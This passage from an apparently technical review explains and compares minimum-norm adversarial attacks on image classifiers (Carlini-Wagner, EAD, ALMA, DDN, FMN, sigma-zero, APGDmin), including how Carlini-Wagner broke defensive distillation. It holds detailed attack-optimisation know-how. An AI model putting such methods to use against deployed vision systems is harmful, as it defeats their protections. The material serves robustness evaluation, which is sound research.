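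The table compares seven candidate loss functions on 1,000 random MNIST instances, with 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each value. It gives the results for randomly chosen target classes. Here p stands for probabilities, and the averages cover successful attacks only.

| Loss | Average ℓ2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% |
| max(highest other p − p_t, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
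| Smoothed version of the probability difference | 3.47 | 44% |
| max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
| Another logarithmic loss in p_t (its formula is misprinted) | 3.58 | 100% |
| max(highest other logit − z_t, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed version of the logit difference | 3.53 | 100% |

The averages in the rows with 44% success are probably low because they cover easier images. Among the losses that always succeeded, the logit difference gave the smallest perturbations, and those from cross-entropy were 25% larger.

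Carlini and Wagner explain the ranking by the need for a single c to work throughout the descent. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example, so one value of c can keep the loss and the distance in balance. The target's probability follows an S-shaped curve. It is almost flat at the original image, where only an enormous c can start the search, and steep near the boundary, where the same c makes the distance term negligible. For the loss max(0.5 − p_t, 0), the average c was about a million. Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it fits less well because taking the logarithm of a small probability undoes most of the flattening.

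**Pixel limits.** The attack replaces each pixel by a new variable wᵢ that can take any value, and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the substitution always gives pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after every step also keeps them in this range, but it can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, a pixel that goes past its limit has zero gradient, and the search can get stuck. Although the tanh substitution became closely associated with the attack, it did no better than clipping after every step in a test with the logit loss. The average distance was 3.47 for the substitution, 3.41 for clipping after every step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective.

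The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable using running averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. It came within 95% of its eventual optimum in 1,000 steps on 92% of runs.

A positive confidence parameter κ requires the target class's logit to exceed all others by at least κ, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary. The larger margin helps adversarial examples transfer to another network. Between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, nearly all adversarial examples transferred at κ = 20. For estimates of the minimal distance, κ should be zero.

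The attack uses bisection to look for the smallest weight c for which it succeeds. Its solution was within 5% of the best one found with any c on 70% of instances, and within 30% on 98%. The best solution came from the same attack, so these figures measure the loss from choosing c badly, but not any error that all values of c share. Carlini and Wagner also suggest restarting from random points near the image, because gradient descent can end in a poor local minimum.

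Each pixel in a stored image must take one of 256 values, and rounding to these values can undo a very small perturbation. When this happens, the attack repairs the result by changing one pixel value at a time.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the loss gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It permanently restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value, then runs the ℓ2 attack again from the last solution. When the ℓ2 attack fails, the ℓ0 version returns the last successful perturbation. A different, smaller set of pixels may still suffice.

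The ℓ∞ norm causes another problem, because its gradient acts only on the largest entry. If two entries are almost equal, gradient descent reduces one while the loss pushes the other up, then swaps them, and makes hardly any progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every entry that exceeds a threshold τ:

c · loss(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all entries are below it. The search ends when any entry is at or above the threshold. For both norms, c starts at a very low value and doubles until the attack succeeds.

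### Original results and defensive distillation

The table compares average distances to the closest wrong class. Each cell lists the Carlini-Wagner result first. JSMA is an older ℓ0 attack that changes the most influential pixels in pairs. Iterative gradient sign repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps.

| Norm | Compared with | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 1.36 / 2.11 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.32 / 0.91 |
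| ℓ0 (pixels) | JSMA, better version | 8.5 / 17 | 5.9 / 20 | 48 / failed |
| ℓ∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.0092 / 0.0078 | 0.004 / 0.004 |

The paper states that its attacks found closer adversarial examples in every case, but on CIFAR-10 the iterative gradient sign method did better in ℓ∞. The reported advantage over DeepFool also looks too large. Carlini and Wagner used their own version of DeepFool, while Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, ran the original code on other networks. They found that DeepFool's ℓ2 distances were larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack by 12% on an ordinary MNIST network and 28% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with the 55% and 400% that Carlini and Wagner reported.

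The attack became famous for breaking defensive distillation. In this defence, one network is trained with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, often 100, which makes its probabilities less extreme. A second network of the same size is then trained to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, but is used at T = 1. In its original evaluation, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

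That same month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke defensive distillation on MNIST with a slightly modified older attack, which succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their three new attacks then succeeded on every image of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defence had made the logits very large, with absolute values that added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. Logits this large push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks that used those gradients made no progress, although adversarial examples were still nearby. A loss based on logits avoids these zero gradients.

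For random target classes, the average ℓ2 distance was 2.2 with distillation and 1.76 without it on MNIST, and 0.60 with it and 0.33 without it on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the distance nearly doubled, but the distilled networks were still far from the near-immunity that weaker attacks had indicated.

### What breaks on a real network

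In the one-dimensional example, each inner minimisation was exact. An attack has to stop after a fixed number of steps, and this alone can spoil the search over c. Suppose we run ten steps of plain gradient descent on the same function, starting from zero with a step size of 0.01. With c = 5, the exact minimiser is 2, but gradient descent reaches only 0.46. The attack fails, and bisection raises c even though c was large enough. With c = 100, gradient descent crosses the boundary on the third step, landing at 2.94, and falls back to 2.55 by the tenth. The attack succeeds, but the perturbation it returns is 28% too large.

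Carlini and Wagner saw a similar effect when they varied c on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but returned larger perturbations. In the exact problem, by contrast, every sufficiently large c is equally good. They suggest that a large c makes the first steps greedy, so the search moves in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, regardless of distance.

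More steps would fix the one-dimensional example, but a network's loss is not convex, so the penalised function can have many local minima. The search may end in a different one depending on c, the starting point and the step size. A failure at some c therefore doesn't prove that c is too small. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) attributes the attack's remaining error to such local minima, based on a network small enough for the minimal perturbation to be computed exactly.

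The repeated searches also require many queries. With 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each, one image and one target class take 200,000 steps, or 400,000 queries. Trying all nine wrong classes takes 3.6 million queries. Later studies usually allow nine values of c, and Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, measured about 156,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image in that setting, 78 times the limit of 2,000 that Cinà and colleagues set in AttackBench. Many of the steps appear to be unnecessary, since reducing them from 10,000 to 1,000 left the median distance at 0.40. Fixing c in advance is not a good way to reduce the queries further, because the best value varies by orders of magnitude between images and between networks.

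### EAD: a penalty method for ℓ1

The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever an entry is unchanged, and ordinary gradient steps rarely land exactly on a kink. They tend to leave small changes in many pixels, which add up. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, minimise

c · loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

with the same logit loss as Carlini and Wagner. Statisticians call this mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 an elastic net, hence the name "elastic-net attack". Setting β to zero gives the Carlini-Wagner objective.

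Each iteration takes a gradient step on the two smooth terms and then pulls every pixel back towards its original value by β. A pixel that differs from its original value by β or less after the gradient step returns to that value. Suppose β = 0.1 and a pixel was originally 0.5. If the gradient step moves it to 0.7, the pull brings it back to 0.6, but if the step moves it only to 0.55, it returns to 0.5. By default, EAD tries nine values of c with 1,000 steps each. It can return the successful example with the smallest ℓ1 distance.

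For random target classes, this reduced the average ℓ1 distance from 22.5 under the Carlini-Wagner attack to 14.1 on MNIST, from 13.6 to 6.1 on CIFAR-10, and from 232 to 41 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 distances rose by 12%, 56% and 127%, respectively. Some improvement in ℓ1 was expected because the Carlini-Wagner attack does not minimise it, but EAD also beat an iterative gradient attack designed for ℓ1, which averaged 32.9 on MNIST and 17.5 on CIFAR-10.

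Chen and colleagues also tried the elastic-net objective with the tanh substitution and Adam. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 only reduced the ℓ1 distance from 22.5 to 22.3, while EAD's fell from 22.6 to 13.6. They attribute the difference to gradient methods being inefficient on functions with kinks. This may be part of the reason, but the two methods were probably not solving the same problem. The standard form of the shrinking step pulls each pixel back by β times the step size, whereas EAD, as printed, pulls it back by β itself. With an initial step size of 0.01, this makes the ℓ1 term at least 100 times heavier than in the stated objective. In the tanh runs at β = 0.01, the ℓ1 term was only about 0.2, compared with about 4 for the squared ℓ2 term, so even a perfect optimiser would have gained little by reducing it.

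### ALMA: updating the weight at every step

Augmented Lagrangian methods replace the search over c with a rule that adjusts the weight based on how far the current point is from satisfying the constraint. The textbook form minimises over δ with the weight fixed, updates the weight, and repeats. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks, so their version, ALMA, updates both δ and the weight at every step.

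Let y be the margin function divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect. Like the margin function, it turns negative once the class changes. ALMA has a weight μ, called the multiplier, and a second parameter ρ that controls how strongly μ responds. At each step it computes a proposed weight:

- μ̂ = μ + 2μρy + ½ρ²y², if y ≥ 0
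- μ̂ = μ / (1 − ρy)², if y < 0

It then moves part of the way there:

μ ← αμ + (1 − α)μ̂.

With μ = ρ = 1, α = 0.9 and y = 0.5, the proposal is 2.125 and the weight rises to 1.11. If y is −0.5 instead, the proposal is 0.44 and the weight falls to 0.94. On a convex problem, the weight should settle at the lowest value that enforces the constraint, which was 4 in the one-dimensional example.

The averaging matters because the raw proposals jump around, and each jump makes the penalty dominate and enlarges the perturbation. On one MNIST image, the final ℓ2 distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has yet to find an adversarial example and has made too little progress towards one over ten steps. After finding the first one, it gradually reduces the step size to a hundredth of its initial value.

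The table gives median ℓ2 distances, averaged over three networks for each dataset, with queries per image in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 0.40 (156,160) | 0.57 (134,955) |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 0.40 (15,950) | 0.57 (14,494) |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.38 (2,000) | 0.35 (2,000) |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.40 (200) | 0.38 (200) |

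The longer Carlini-Wagner run used 67 to 78 times as many queries as ALMA's longer version and found larger perturbations. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA succeeded on every image and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 3%.

ALMA's advantage was less consistent for ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, ALMA with 1,000 steps had a median perturbation size of 3.69, against 5.44 for EAD, which used about three times as many queries. On ImageNet, the medians were 12.10 for ALMA and 12.83 for EAD. When both attacks had a tenth of the steps, EAD's median on ImageNet was lower, at 13.87 against 19.79, although it used 736 queries to ALMA's 200.

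### PDGD and PDPGD: two updates in one run

Matyasko and Chau treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation and the other chooses the weights. Their primal-dual gradient descent attack, PDGD, uses two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, that add up to 1, and their ratio λ₂/λ₁ plays the part of c. At each step it makes two updates:

- δ ← δ − θ₁ · gradient of [λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e^m)], followed by clipping to the pixel limits
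- λ ← λ + θ₂ · (direction set by the class test), followed by a projection that makes the weights add up to 1

Here m is the margin function and θ₁ and θ₂ are step sizes. The class test raises λ₂ while the network still classifies the input correctly and allows it to fall once the class has changed. This update depends only on whether the attack has succeeded, whereas ALMA's depends on the size of the margin. PDGD updates the weights on a logarithmic scale, which keeps them positive.

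The proximal version, PDPGD, handles non-smooth norms. It leaves the norm out of the gradient and applies a separate shrinking operation after each step, as EAD does for ℓ1. The operation depends on the norm. For ℓ0, it sets small changes to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For ℓ∞, it lowers the largest entries to a common level. For example, a shrinkage of 0.05 turns the changes (0.50, 0.49, 0.10) into (0.47, 0.47, 0.10). Both large entries go down in the same step, which avoids the oscillation that forced Carlini and Wagner to use a threshold.

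One run of Matyasko and Chau's attack takes 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. They report that on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in ℓ2, the attack took 1,157 seconds with ten random starts and 10,054 with a hundred, compared with 15,230 for Carlini-Wagner. The step counts imply about 11,000 queries per image with ten starts and 101,000 with a hundred, including a final refinement, compared with at most 180,000 for Carlini-Wagner. Using a hundred starts therefore removes most of the saving.

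The next table gives average ℓ2 distances. The primal-dual attack was run with 10 starts and again with 100 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with 1 and again with 10 on Restricted ImageNet. Carlini-Wagner ran for only 1,000 steps per value of c on Restricted ImageNet.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | Primal-dual, fewer starts | Primal-dual, more starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
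| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 2.08 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ2) | 2.34 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.213 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ2) | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.682 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
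| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training (ℓ2) | 3.65 | 3.56 | 3.54 |

On seven of the nine networks, the Carlini-Wagner averages were 3% to 11% larger than the best primal-dual ones. On the other two they were almost twice as large. One of these was the MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, where DeepFool had also done very badly. The extra starts reduced the distance by at most 5%, so ten starts, or even one, gave most of the benefit.

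### Why duality gives no usable lower bound

Penalty weights and multipliers come from duality theory, which does provide lower bounds. Consider the minimal perturbation. It changes the class, so its loss is zero and its penalised value is simply d(x)². The lowest penalised value over all perturbations can't be higher than that. For every c ≥ 0, therefore,

min over δ of [‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ)] ≤ d(x)².

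This is weak duality, and it holds whether or not the problem is convex. In the one-dimensional example with c = 2, the minimiser is 1 and the penalised value is 1 + 2 = 3. The minimal distance is therefore at least √3 ≈ 1.73, even though the attack fails at this c. With c = 4, the bound is exactly 2.

The inequality needs the global minimum of the penalised function. Gradient descent supplies only the value at the point where it stopped, which can be higher than both the global minimum and d(x)², so running the Carlini-Wagner attack does not by itself yield a certified lower bound.

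The earlier three-class example shows how wrong the result can be. The correct class led its rivals by 4 − x and 10 + 10x, and the minimal distance from x = 0 was 1, to the left. With c = 8 and the clipped margin as the loss, gradient descent from zero moves right and stops at x = 4, where the penalised value is 16. Treating this as the global minimum would lead to the false conclusion that no perturbation smaller than 4 succeeds. The global minimum is at x = −1, where the value is 1, and it gives the correct bound. Finding the global minimum in a deep network is in general no easier than the original problem, because with a large enough c it is usually the minimal perturbation itself.

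Clipping the loss at zero also matters. The ordinary Lagrangian does not clip the margin function, and on a non-convex problem its best lower bound can be less than the true minimum even when every inner minimisation is exact. In the three-class example, the best choice of c (about 0.242) gives a lower bound of about 0.955 on d(x)², whose true value is 1. This difference, called the duality gap, can be much larger in other problems.

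ALMA and PDGD don't compute a dual bound either. Rony and colleagues consider it an advantage that augmented Lagrangian methods avoid solving the dual problem, which can be intractable or unstable without convexity. In PDGD, the perturbation update uses a smooth loss and the weight update uses the yes-or-no class test, so the two players optimise different functions. Matyasko and Chau acknowledge that this makes the game non-zero-sum, with a weaker kind of equilibrium. Even if both updates converge, the final weights don't certify a lower bound on the minimal distance.

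## Attacks that adjust the size of the perturbation as they run

Another group of minimum-norm attacks avoids the computationally intensive search for a penalty weight. These attacks use gradient steps to choose the perturbation's direction and a separate rule to set its size. If the current perturbation succeeds, the next one is slightly smaller, and if it fails, the next one is slightly larger. A single run of 100 to 1,000 steps can then replace the whole search.

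### DDN

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, introduced an ℓ2 attack of this kind called DDN. (Some of them later designed ALMA.) DDN starts from the original image with a radius ε of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point and scale it to length α.
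2. Add the scaled gradient to the current perturbation.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current point was adversarial, and by 1 + γ if it was not.
4. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε, which puts the new point on the sphere of radius ε around the original image.
5. Clip the pixels to their limits and, if required, round them to the 256 values that a stored image allows.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. In the original experiments, γ was 0.05, and α fell from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve.

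The scaling in step 1 is needed because the cross-entropy gradient is often tiny at first and grows by orders of magnitude during the search, so no fixed multiple of it would give a sensible step throughout. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so in a penalty method it can outweigh the size term. This is not a problem in DDN, because the radius depends only on whether the class has changed.

### The arithmetic of the radius

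With γ = 0.05, each success multiplies the radius by 0.95, so twenty successes in a row shrink it from 1 to 0.36. The typical attack distance on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is about 0.13. DDN needs 40 successes to reach that radius, which is a large part of a 100-step run.

Rony and colleagues chose γ = 0.05 so that 100 steps could reach the smallest possible change to a stored image, which is one pixel value moved by 1/255. Because of rounding, the radius has to fall to about 1.5/255 = 0.0059, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.0059. With 1,000 steps, a γ of 0.005 would have been enough, but they kept 0.05 for the longer runs too.

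A fixed γ limits how precisely the attack can find the boundary. Suppose the direction has settled and perturbations along it succeed at lengths of 0.35 or more. The radius 0.3585 succeeds and the next one, 0.3406, fails, so at first the answer can be about 5% too large. But a failure and a success together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, or 1 − γ². The successful radii therefore fall slowly, from 0.3585 to 0.3576 to 0.3567, and reach 0.3505 after nine such pairs. Removing a 5% error this way takes about 40 steps, provided the direction stays the same.

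DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes, whereas DDN keeps following the gradient and can still improve the perturbation's direction. For example, on the earlier parabola, 1 − x − 8y², with input (0, 0.001), DeepFool returned a distance of 1.00 and SuperDeepFool 0.73. DDN's first three points are roughly (1, 0.02), (0.99, 0.15) and (0.75, 0.58). All three are already in the other class, and the gradient keeps turning the perturbation towards the nearer arm of the parabola while the radius shrinks. By step 22 the radius is 0.36, close to the minimal distance of 0.347.

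When DDN starts from the origin itself, it stays on the axis and returns 1, as DeepFool does. On the earlier three-class example, it settles near 4, although the minimal distance is 1. The rule for the radius improves the distance in the direction given by the gradient, but it doesn't make the attack search other directions.

### DDN against the Carlini-Wagner attack

The table gives median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with the average number of gradients in brackets. The ImageNet network is Inception v3.

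| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41 (54,007) | 1.45 (100) | 1.43 (1,000) | 2.29 (98) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.133 (100) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.150 (25) |
| ImageNet | 0.398 (21,309) | 0.323 (100) | 0.319 (1,000) | 0.266 (41) |

On ImageNet, DDN with 100 steps took 10 minutes to attack the 1,000 images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 steps as well, its best median perturbation size was 0.96, three times DDN's.

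DeepFool had the lowest median on ImageNet, though its mean (0.380) was higher than DDN's with 1,000 steps (0.362). Rounding may explain the low median. DDN's results are for rounded images, and if DeepFool's are not, its task was easier. Rounding removes any change below about 0.002, and a perturbation of length 0.266 spread evenly over Inception's 268,203 inputs would change each one by only 0.0005.

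DDN did not always find smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack. On an ordinary Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, DDN's median perturbation size with 1,000 steps was 0.137, while Carlini-Wagner's was 0.127. On an MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, DDN's median was smaller, at 1.90 compared with 2.11. But taking the smallest result of DDN, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool for each image gave a median of 1.83, so DDN's median was too high by almost 4% or more.

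### FMN: a first estimate, a shrinking γ and other norms

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Its attack, FMN, follows the gradient of the margin function m instead of the cross-entropy, and it handles the radius differently in three ways.

Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN sets the radius with the linear formula:

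ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q.

The first term is the distance already covered, and the second is the estimated distance remaining. In the earlier linear example, with scores from 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, a first step of length 1 reduces the gap from 10 to 5. The formula then gives 1 + 5/5 = 2, the exact ℓ2 distance. In a deep network the result is only a guess, but it avoids a long series of increases or decreases from an arbitrary starting radius.

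After the first success, FMN multiplies the radius by 1 − γ or 1 + γ as DDN does, except that γ decreases during the run. At step k of K it is

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

With γ₀ = 0.05, γ_K = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the radius changes by 2.5% at step 500 and by 0.13% at step 900. After a success, FMN also caps the new radius at the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far.

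The third change is to the projection. DDN stretches perturbations shorter than ε, which works badly with norms that favour sparse changes. FMN keeps those perturbations as they are and shrinks longer ones to the permitted size by a method that depends on the norm. The table shows the effect on a perturbation of (0.50, 0.30, 0.05).

| Norm | Radius | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | scale all entries | (0.34, 0.21, 0.03) |
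| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | cut each entry to at most 0.3 | (0.30, 0.30, 0.05) |
| ℓ1 | 0.6 | subtract a common amount, here 0.1, stopping at zero | (0.40, 0.20, 0) |
| ℓ0 | 2 | keep the two largest entries | (0.50, 0.30, 0) |

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with other attacks on seven networks after 1,000 forward passes per run. Each cell below contains two median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks. For the first, they ran the attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest result. For the second, they tuned one setting for the whole dataset.

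| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.49 / 1.63 | 1.46 / 1.47 | 1.41 / 1.61 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 4.22 / 5.15 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 1.23 / 1.42 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ2) | 2.78 / 3.71 | 2.56 / 2.62 | 2.50 / 2.61 |
| MNIST, training for provable robustness | – | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.94 / 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
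| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ∞) with extra data | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ2) | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack had far fewer steps here than it normally uses, so the results in its column are worse than it can achieve. The results for DDN and FMN are close, though FMN did clearly better on the MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training and clearly worse on the one trained for provable robustness. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps on such networks.

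FMN's advantage was larger in ℓ1, where no version of DDN existed. With settings chosen per image, it found smaller perturbations than FAB and BB on all seven networks. (BB starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original input.) On the first CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation sizes were 3.04 for FMN, 3.75 for BB and 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ∞, FMN's result was within 3% of the best competing attack's on every network.

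Both methods converge quickly. In ℓ2, FMN needed 7 to 190 forward passes to come within 10% of its final median, and DDN needed 4 to 474. Both were slowest on the network trained for provable robustness.

### σ-zero: counting changed entries

Because the ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, FMN's steps take no account of how many entries they alter, and only its projection limits the number. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

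S(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47 and a change of 0.001 contributes only 0.001. For an image with n entries, the attack minimises

max(m(x + δ), 0) + S(δ)/n.

The published loss also adds 1 while the classification is correct, which has no effect on the gradient. The loss resembles that of a penalty method, except that the weight 1/n is fixed. While the network classifies the input correctly, both terms contribute to the gradient. Once the input is misclassified, the first term is zero, so the steps only remove changes. The attack divides each gradient by its largest entry, so the small factor 1/n doesn't make these later steps small.

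The smooth function is almost flat near zero, so it leaves many tiny changes in place. After every step, σ-zero therefore cancels all changes smaller than a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises by 0.01 times the current step size when the perturbation succeeds, and falls by the same amount when it fails, much as DDN shrinks its radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The step size starts at 1 and decreases along a cosine curve. In the first step, any entry whose gradient is below 30% of the largest therefore returns to its original value.

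Cinà and colleagues tested the attack with parts removed. With only the smooth function, it changed a median of 3,004 of the 3,072 entries on one CIFAR-10 network. Adding a fixed threshold reduced this to 505, and scaling the gradient as well reduced it to 32. Letting the threshold adapt then made no further difference to the median, and on a second network it only lowered it from 21 to 20. Without gradient scaling, though, the adaptive threshold lowered the first network's median from 505 to 65. Cinà and colleagues call every component essential, but these figures suggest that the adaptive threshold matters mainly when the gradient isn't scaled.

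The next table compares the median number of entries each attack changed, counting the three colour values of a pixel separately. Each attack used about 2,000 queries per image. BB started from an image the network already assigned to another class.

| Network | FMN | BB | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ∞) with extra data | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ1) | 52 | 34 | 32 |
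| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, transformer with adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 58 | 31 | 23 |

BB came close on several networks but was very slow, taking 232 seconds per image on the ordinary ImageNet network compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

FMN did poorly partly because Cinà and colleagues ran it with its default settings. Pintor and colleagues had also used it to attack the network in the first row, though on fewer images. FMN's median was 17 with one tuned setting for all images, and 11 with the best of twelve runs per image, the same as σ-zero's. But σ-zero needed only one run with default settings, and its settings matter much less. Its median stayed between 12 and 14 on one CIFAR-10 network and between 5 and 7 on ImageNet when σ was varied between 10⁻⁷ and 0.1 and the initial threshold between 0 and 0.5.

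### Fixed-budget attacks as distance estimators

Auto-PGD (APGD), the most widely used form of projected gradient descent, takes gradient steps inside a ball of fixed radius ε. When progress stalls, it halves its step size and resumes from the best point so far. As with other fixed-budget attacks, researchers can get a distance from it by bisecting on ε. Seven runs narrow a range of 0 to 1 to a width of 1/128.

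Bisection has two drawbacks. It splits the computation among many runs, so with 2,000 queries and ten budgets, each run gets only 100 steps. It also treats every failed run as if no adversarial perturbation existed within that budget. Suppose the minimal distance is 0.2 and APGD succeeds at 0.5 but fails at 0.25. Every later run has a budget between 0.25 and 0.5, so the final answer will usually be at least 25% too large.

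Despite this, APGD with a search over budgets was among the strongest attacks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ when Cinà and colleagues tested it for AttackBench. Its results depended heavily on the details of the search. One library started APGD from five random points at each budget, while the original code used one. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the library's version scored 26% and the original 91%, on a scale where 100% matches the best result of all the attacks together. The extra starts used up the queries before the search reached the smaller budgets.

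APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, adjusts the radius within a single run. It works as follows:

1. Set the initial radius for each image with a first-order estimate, using the dual norm of the gradient.
2. Take an APGD step and project the result onto the current ball.
3. After a success, shrink the radius towards the size of the best perturbation found so far. After a failure, enlarge it. The rate of change decreases along a cosine curve.
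4. Change the step size in proportion to the radius, so that a 10% smaller ball also means a 10% smaller step.
5. At checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example.

Steps 1 and 3 come from FMN, and the rest is APGD with small changes. The ℓ1 version drops APGD's momentum and updates only some of the entries at each step. It also projects onto the intersection of the ℓ1 ball and the pixel limits, whereas FMN projects onto the ball first and then clips the pixels, which can leave part of the allowed size unused.

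The evidence for APGDmin is indirect. Scionis and colleagues used a selection procedure to divide 12,000 queries per image among seven attacks, aiming for the smallest distances overall. APGDmin received 9,000 of them in ℓ1, 7,500 in ℓ∞ and 2,900 in ℓ2. FMN received 300 in ℓ1 and 1,000 in ℓ∞, and DDN, which competed only in ℓ2, received none. This shows that APGDmin found some improvements that the other attacks did not, but not how far its distances are from the minimum.

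### Settings that change the answer

These attacks have no penalty weight, but they still need tuning. The effect was clearest on the MNIST network trained for provable robustness, where FMN's median perturbation size was 0.94 with settings chosen per image and 1.56 with a single setting for all images. DDN's rose from 0.79 to 1.15. The settings for DDN were the initial radius, between 0.03 and 3, and the number of steps. For FMN they were the initial γ and step size, and Pintor and colleagues also tried an adversarial starting point.

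The right step size depends on the norm. FMN scales its gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1 whatever norm it is minimising, so on CIFAR-10 a step spread evenly over all entries changes each by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues compensated with initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000 for ℓ∞, compared with 1 to 10 for the other norms. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) removed the mismatch by moving in the steepest direction for the chosen norm. For ℓ∞, this means changing every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

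Mura and colleagues also made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable and automated the tuning. For each combination, they run the attack with a few settings and fit a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size for other settings. They use the model to choose the next setting to try, balancing settings that look promising against unexplored ones. On 12 robust networks, the tuned attack found smaller perturbations than the attacks it was compared with. But the tuning must be repeated for each new network, and every trial is a complete run of the attack on a set of validation images, so the method takes more computation than the final run alone.

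The initial radius matters less in FMN. Mura and colleagues dropped the first-order estimate of it and started with no limit on the radius. In preliminary experiments, the estimate had saved queries early in the run but had not substantially changed the final result.

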